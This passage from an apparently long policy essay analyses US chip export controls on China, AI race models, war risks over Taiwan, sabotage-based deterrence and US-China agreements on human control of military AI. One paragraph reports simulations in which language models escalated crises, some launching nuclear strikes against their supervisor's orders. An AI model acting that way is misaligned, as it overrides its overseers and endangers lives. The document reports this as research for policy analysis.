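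Chinese forces and their suppliers have sought restricted chips, and some have got them. Probasco and colleagues found requests for Nvidia and AMD chips. Reuters reported in January 2024 that the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university under American restrictions for its military work, had bought six Nvidia A100s in May 2023. It also reported that a PLA unit in Wuxi had asked suppliers for three A100s and one H100. The Wall Street Journal found in 2023 that the institute that designs China's nuclear weapons had bought American chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, although the United States had restricted sales to it since 1997.

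The evidence about larger suppliers is weaker. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

The documented military purchases are tiny. Six A100s, which do the work of about two H100s, are plenty for training a program to recognise ships but far too few for building a frontier model. These cases show that the controls can't keep a handful of chips from a determined buyer, but few of their supporters ever expected them to. The controls were more likely to affect the PLA through the quality of the civilian models it can adopt, and procurement records contain little evidence of that effect.

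Almost nothing is known about how the restrictions have affected China's fighting strength. No public source identifies a Chinese weapon, exercise or operation that suffered from a lack of chips. China hasn't fought a war since the restrictions began, and its units don't publish what they couldn't do. Perry World House calls the chip shortage the biggest threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but China could miss that goal even if its military got all the compute it wanted. Better evidence would be a military project that the PLA delayed or scaled down because it couldn't get chips, or a hacking group that kept using an old model because it lacked the hardware to run a newer one.

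The restrictions may even have helped the PLA in one respect. If they push it to build its systems on Huawei chips in peacetime, losing American supplies in a war will harm it less.

### What the restrictions have cost

Nvidia's losses are the easiest to measure. When the United States began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and materials it could no longer use, and it couldn't ship another $2.5 billion of orders that quarter. China had already bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s.

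Other American companies have lost money too. In 2024 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that when the US government restricted sales to Chinese customers, the share prices of their American suppliers fell by about 2.5% more than expected, a total loss of some $130 billion in market value. The suppliers also became less profitable and employed fewer people, and the economists found no sign that the suppliers had replaced their Chinese customers with American or allied ones. The study covered many kinds of technology, so AI chips account for only part of the loss.

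China can retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets, which manufacturers need for electric motors and many weapons. SemiAnalysis reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart those shipments. Beijing was responding to American tariffs as well as to the chip controls.

There is no good estimate of the restrictions' total cost to America's allies. ASML earned more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024 and expects about 20% this year. Part of that fall would have happened even without the restrictions, because Chinese factories had bought extra machines while they still could.

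## Does racing to stay ahead make war or accidents more likely?

A country racing to stay ahead may field AI that it hasn't tested properly, and a rival that expects to fall behind may become more willing to fight. Pete Hegseth addressed the danger of haste in one sentence of the Department of War's January strategy, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

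### What the sentence trades off

Hegseth compared the harm from fielding AI late with the harm from fielding AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. He also grouped testing and certification with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding" and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

The case for fielding a military AI tool early depends heavily on whether a war is assumed. Suppose a targeting tool has a 5% chance of failing badly, which six more months of testing would cut to 2%, and that it would turn defeat into victory in one war out of ten. If a war is under way and will end within six months, waiting adds 10 percentage points to the chance of defeat. In peacetime, waiting matters only if a war breaks out during those six months. If the chance of war is 2% per year, waiting adds 0.1 points to the chance of defeat, while the testing removes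 3 points from the chance of a bad failure. Fielding the tool at once is then right only if losing a war is more than 30 times as bad as the failure.

It could easily be that much worse than one botched operation, but not that much worse than a failure that started a war. Hegseth applied a single ranking to everything from office paperwork to managing battles. In his defence, a military that tests every tool for six extra months is always six months behind where it could be, which may weaken deterrence even if no war comes.

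Simulations provide some evidence of how misaligned models might behave in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which five language models, including GPT-4, made decisions for rival nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. In a later study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't prevent it. Both studies used games and models that are now outdated, so a commander can't use the results to estimate how often a current system would do this.

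Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear that officials will take wartime thinking much further. Recalling the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", they argue that leaders who find it unacceptable to fall behind might tolerate a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI altogether.

### A model of a race

Haste on one side can also cause haste on the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how far this could go between teams competing to build a very powerful AI.

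Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its speed is its ability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at 1 each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster.

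Take two teams that know each other's ability, with one ahead by a lead of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the trailing team, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It won't try to overtake as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

So the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

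| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

A lead of 1 is just long enough to cover the delay that complete precautions would cause. If they would delay a model by ten months, a two-month lead counts as 0.2 and a six-month lead as 0.6.

Supporters of chip restrictions can reasonably argue that a country with a narrow lead risks losing it by taking time to be careful, and that slowing its rival gives it that time. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued similarly in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of that lead to make its AI safe.

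But enmity matters as much as the lead. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the safety level is 0.6. If restrictions raise the lead to 0.4 but the resentment they cause raises enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. Anyone who uses the model to defend restrictions therefore needs to show that the restrictions raise the lead by a larger proportion than they raise enmity.

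The lead that matters is the one over the second-ranked team. For a leading American laboratory, that team is usually another American laboratory, so holding China back doesn't widen the lead. The danger also rises with the number of teams. With enmity at 1 and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The American government could set safety rules for all its own companies at once, which would make the lead over China matter more.

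### What the model leaves out

In the model, the leader uses its whole lead to work on safety because it fears the disaster. Real leaders may prefer to use it to get further ahead. Hegseth claimed that the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI and concluded that it should go faster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make the same objection to Aschenbrenner, who assumed that Washington would treat safety as an important goal. They see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

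In the model, a disaster also ruins everyone equally, which gives each team a reason to be careful. Most military accidents harm some parties much more than others. For example, when faulty targeting kills foreign civilians, the state that made the mistake bears only a small part of the harm, so it may take less care than the model implies.

The trailing side also has few choices in the model. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when a trailing state will use a risky technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up with the leader. If they are very hostile, a wider gap can increase the danger, because a state that expects to lose may take the risk of using the unsafe technology. This is nearly the opposite of the result that supports widening a lead, and it applies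 to the kind of rivalry assumed in the case for chip restrictions.

The country that loses the race may still build its own AI later and have its own disaster. A wider American lead might make American laboratories more careful, but it wouldn't make Chinese laboratories more careful.

### When it helps to know a rival's position

Armstrong and colleagues found that good intelligence can make a race more dangerous, because two teams that can see they are almost level have a strong incentive to cut corners. They modelled two teams with an enmity of 1 and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. The average chance of disaster was zero if neither team knew anyone's ability, even its own, 33% if each team knew only its own ability, and 42% if each knew both abilities.

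Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this depends on how much luck is involved. In their version the faster team only has a better chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × advantage in speed))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the race's "decisiveness". A speed advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 98% chance if m is 20. Higher decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because a competitor can give up a little safety for a much better chance of winning.

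When rivals learn each other's positions in the race, they compete less if they are far apart and take more risks if they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this openness makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

Historical cases suggest that knowing a rival's capabilities can either speed up a race or restrain it. The Soviet launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that the two countries were close in space technology, and President Eisenhower, who had not made speed a priority, then hurried the American satellite programme. During the missile gap, secrecy led the United States to overestimate the Soviet force and build far more missiles than it needed to match it. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to study an atomic bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to support it had he known that Germany would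 fail to build one.

It is hard to say which case the United States and China are in. Anyone can test the public models, but estimates of China's lag in 2026 ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months, and the best models may be secret. If the contest is decisive, a mistaken report that China has caught up could be as harmful as a true one.

### Two routes to war

None of these models includes the possibility that one side attacks the other. International relations theorists describe two ways a race could lead to such an attack.

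In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to defend itself make another less secure, and the other's response then seems to confirm the first state's fear. AI makes such misunderstandings easy because a data centre used for online shopping can quickly be switched to planning air strikes. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes how "reasonable hedging" by one side can look like aggression to the other. Chip restrictions are a good example. American officials present them as a way of keeping advanced computing from the PLA, while the *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 treats them as unilateral controls that split the world's AI industry. Chinese leaders then have more reason to build up their own chip industry, and American officials have more reason to restrict its access to chipmaking machines.

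A commitment problem can cause a war even if neither side misunderstands the other. James Fearon, an American political scientist, set out the logic in 1995. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. In peace, each can expect a share that matches its chance of winning a war. One state is in decline. It has an even chance of winning this year, so fighting now is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to it. Next year its rival will have better weapons, and the declining state's chance will fall to 20%. It would then have to settle for about 20, so it does better to fight now. A permanent split of 45 to 55 in the rising state's favour would leave both better off than a war, but nobody could make the rising state keep to it once it was stronger.

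A small shift in power isn't enough to justify war. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 45%, waiting would be worth 45 and fighting now would be worth 40. With nuclear weapons, the losses from war might be 1,000 instead of 10, and then no shift in power could justify starting a war over a dispute worth 100.

The main reason to doubt that China or the United States would attack the other to stop its AI is that both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders who believed that a rival was about to gain complete dominance would think the stakes far higher than they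 were then.

The record suggests that states mostly strike rivals that can't hit back as hard. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first bomb test in 1964, but President Johnson decided against it. The United States and Israel did attack Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1997 statistical study that found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but nuclear build-ups were not.

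### Chips, oil and Taiwan

The American oil embargo on Japan is the most worrying precedent for denying a rival something it needs. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off about four-fifths of Japan's oil supply, hoping to stop its conquests in Asia. Japan had at most two years of oil in reserve, and its leaders chose to go to war while they still had fuel for their ships.

Chip restrictions leave China in a much less desperate position than the 1941 oil embargo left Japan. Japan's fleet couldn't have left port once its oil ran out. Chips that Chinese companies have already installed keep working, and Huawei can make more, so China's leaders face slower progress in one technology. They may not even believe that they are in decline. If they expect Chinese companies to catch up, they have a reason to wait.

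The danger is greatest over Taiwan, because it makes most of the world's leading AI chips and China claims it as its territory. A war that wrecked TSMC's factories would once have cut Chinese companies off from the best chips. The restrictions have already taken away most of that supply, so China now has less of it to lose, while the United States would lose far more computing power in absolute terms. In a crisis, a Chinese leader who feared an American lead in AI could see some advantage in stopping the factories.

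I would not put much weight on this for a decision as large as an invasion.

Restricting China's computing power probably makes a war over Taiwan slightly more attractive to Beijing, but such a war had very little appeal to begin with. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than its interest in AI, and its leaders would worry first about whether a landing would succeed and what sanctions would follow. China's economy is also more exposed than America's to an interruption in chip supplies.

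### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states could keep the peace by using the temptation to attack a rival's AI as a deterrent. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is named after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed about to gain complete dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to overt cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Because every state would expect this response, none would try to gain such dominance.

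Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the main red line that should trigger an attack is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They also want states to agree on steps of escalation, let each other verify what they are doing, and avoid protecting data centres so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible.

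Critics have attacked almost every part of this:

- Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the threat may not deter. A state that stops its project loses it, and so does a state whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. A state that stops voluntarily also keeps its data centres.
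- Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, written with Oscar Delaney, doubts that a state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one.
- David Abecassis thinks that the recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja point to forecasts of months or years.
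- AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't reliably see how far a rival has got.

The most serious problem seems to be that satellites can reveal a large data centre but not whether the AI inside is designing its successor. A state that guesses wrong may start a war over a threat that doesn't exist. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. That is fair, but under their proposal states would also prepare sabotage in advance, which can look much like preparing a first strike.

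The proposal also conflicts with the American aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible", because the proposal's logic implies that a very large lead invites sabotage.

Other RAND researchers want to make losing the race less harmful. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also proposes that the United States deter conflict by becoming more resilient. In the race model's terms, resilience lowers enmity because a rival's success does less harm to a country that can withstand it.

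### Is this an arms race?

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, objected to the phrase "AI arms race" in a 2021 article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Political scientists usually reserve "arms race" for rivals that increase military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. AI was a tiny part of defence budgets, and the 2021 commission's estimate for core military AI was about 0.2% of American defence spending. Scharre also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most of the competition is commercial. He still thought the competition was dangerous, because armed forces that fear falling behind may skimp on testing and because faster weapons leave people less time to keep control.

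Scharre's point about definitions still matters, even though the spending figures are dated and Hegseth wrote of an "AI arms race" in 2026. Countries can compete hard in military AI without racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues accept that China wants to be strong in AI but see little public evidence that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They note that a US government fully committed to a race would hardly have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. They worry that talk of a race could start one, because China may feel forced to join.

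In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines how governments and companies use the idea of a race to argue against safety rules. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds three assumptions behind it: that a lead will last, that rules greatly slow innovation, and that the speed gained by removing them makes a country safer.

Abiri's attack on the first assumption relies partly on a weak statistic, a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The gap in scores on easy tests can shrink while the lag in months hardly changes. Even so, a lead of four to nine months is short, and the effects of an accident or a weakened safety rule can last much longer. On innovation, Abiri argues that environmental standards helped to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. That shows that rules can encourage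 new products, but testing a targeting program could still take time.

### Does restraint invite defeat?

Those who favour moving quickly reply that rules bind only the side that adopts them. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and that authoritarian states were already using AI to strengthen their armed forces. OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

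The race model partly supports the argument for staying ahead. If a careful country with a safety level of 0.8 slows down and loses to one with a level of 0.3, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 70%, so restraint by the more careful side can make everyone less safe. But the argument depends on the rival being close behind and less careful, which each side tends to assume about the other.

Safety does not always slow a country down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that competition in AI is partly a marathon, in which losses from accidents and misuse must be subtracted from a country's gains. The US Navy, for example, lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, the last of them the *Thresher*, with 129 people aboard. It then introduced a strict programme of inspection and certification called SUBSAFE. The Navy has not lost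 a certified submarine since, and its submarines remained among the best in the world throughout the Cold War.

A submarine design lasts for decades, whereas an AI model may be out of date within a year, so the Navy had longer to make up for the time spent on careful checks. But AI accidents also cause delays. After the strike on the school in Minab, Central Command had to tighten its procedures during a war.

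### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two different versions of what they agreed. In one, people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without a person. A drone that picks its own target would break the broader promise but might well comply with the narrower one.

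Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Requiring a human to be "involved" is also a weak standard, because an officer who approves a target every 72 seconds is involved. If David Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision at Minab, that strike would also have met the standard.

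The understanding hasn't slowed the competition. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese access to rented chips that week. The promise could still be useful, since the United States and the Soviet Union also made agreements about nuclear weapons while they competed in almost everything else.

### What could inspectors check?

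Those nuclear agreements worked partly because inspectors could take measurements. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two looked alike from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by detecting the neutrons they gave off.

Inspections can't show whether a person approved a strike. Two drones that look identical may run different software, and their owner can change it minutes after the inspectors leave. Electronic records of each approval would help, but no armed force would give a rival its targeting records, and any it did share could be falsified. Researchers also can't yet examine a model's internal workings well enough to prove how it will behave. Large data centres are easier to check, since inspectors could count chips and perhaps confirm where they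 are. But those checks would verify a limit on computing power, which neither government has proposed to the other.

For now, Fujimoto and Benz see more promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits on weapons. One successful example was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft that met at close quarters. The United States and China could take similar measures for uncrewed ships and aircraft, such as agreeing on signals that show when one is operating without a pilot or setting up a hotline to report malfunctions.

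Research by Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests that if two countries are nearly level in AI and a small advantage would be decisive, revealing how capable their models are could make both take more risks. Sharing ways to test and control AI is safer, because it makes precautions easier for both sides without revealing how far ahead either is. Rendall and colleagues think such joint work might succeed even if stricter agreements fail.

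Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A text that defined a "major" operation and set out what the person approving it must check would not reveal either side's secrets.
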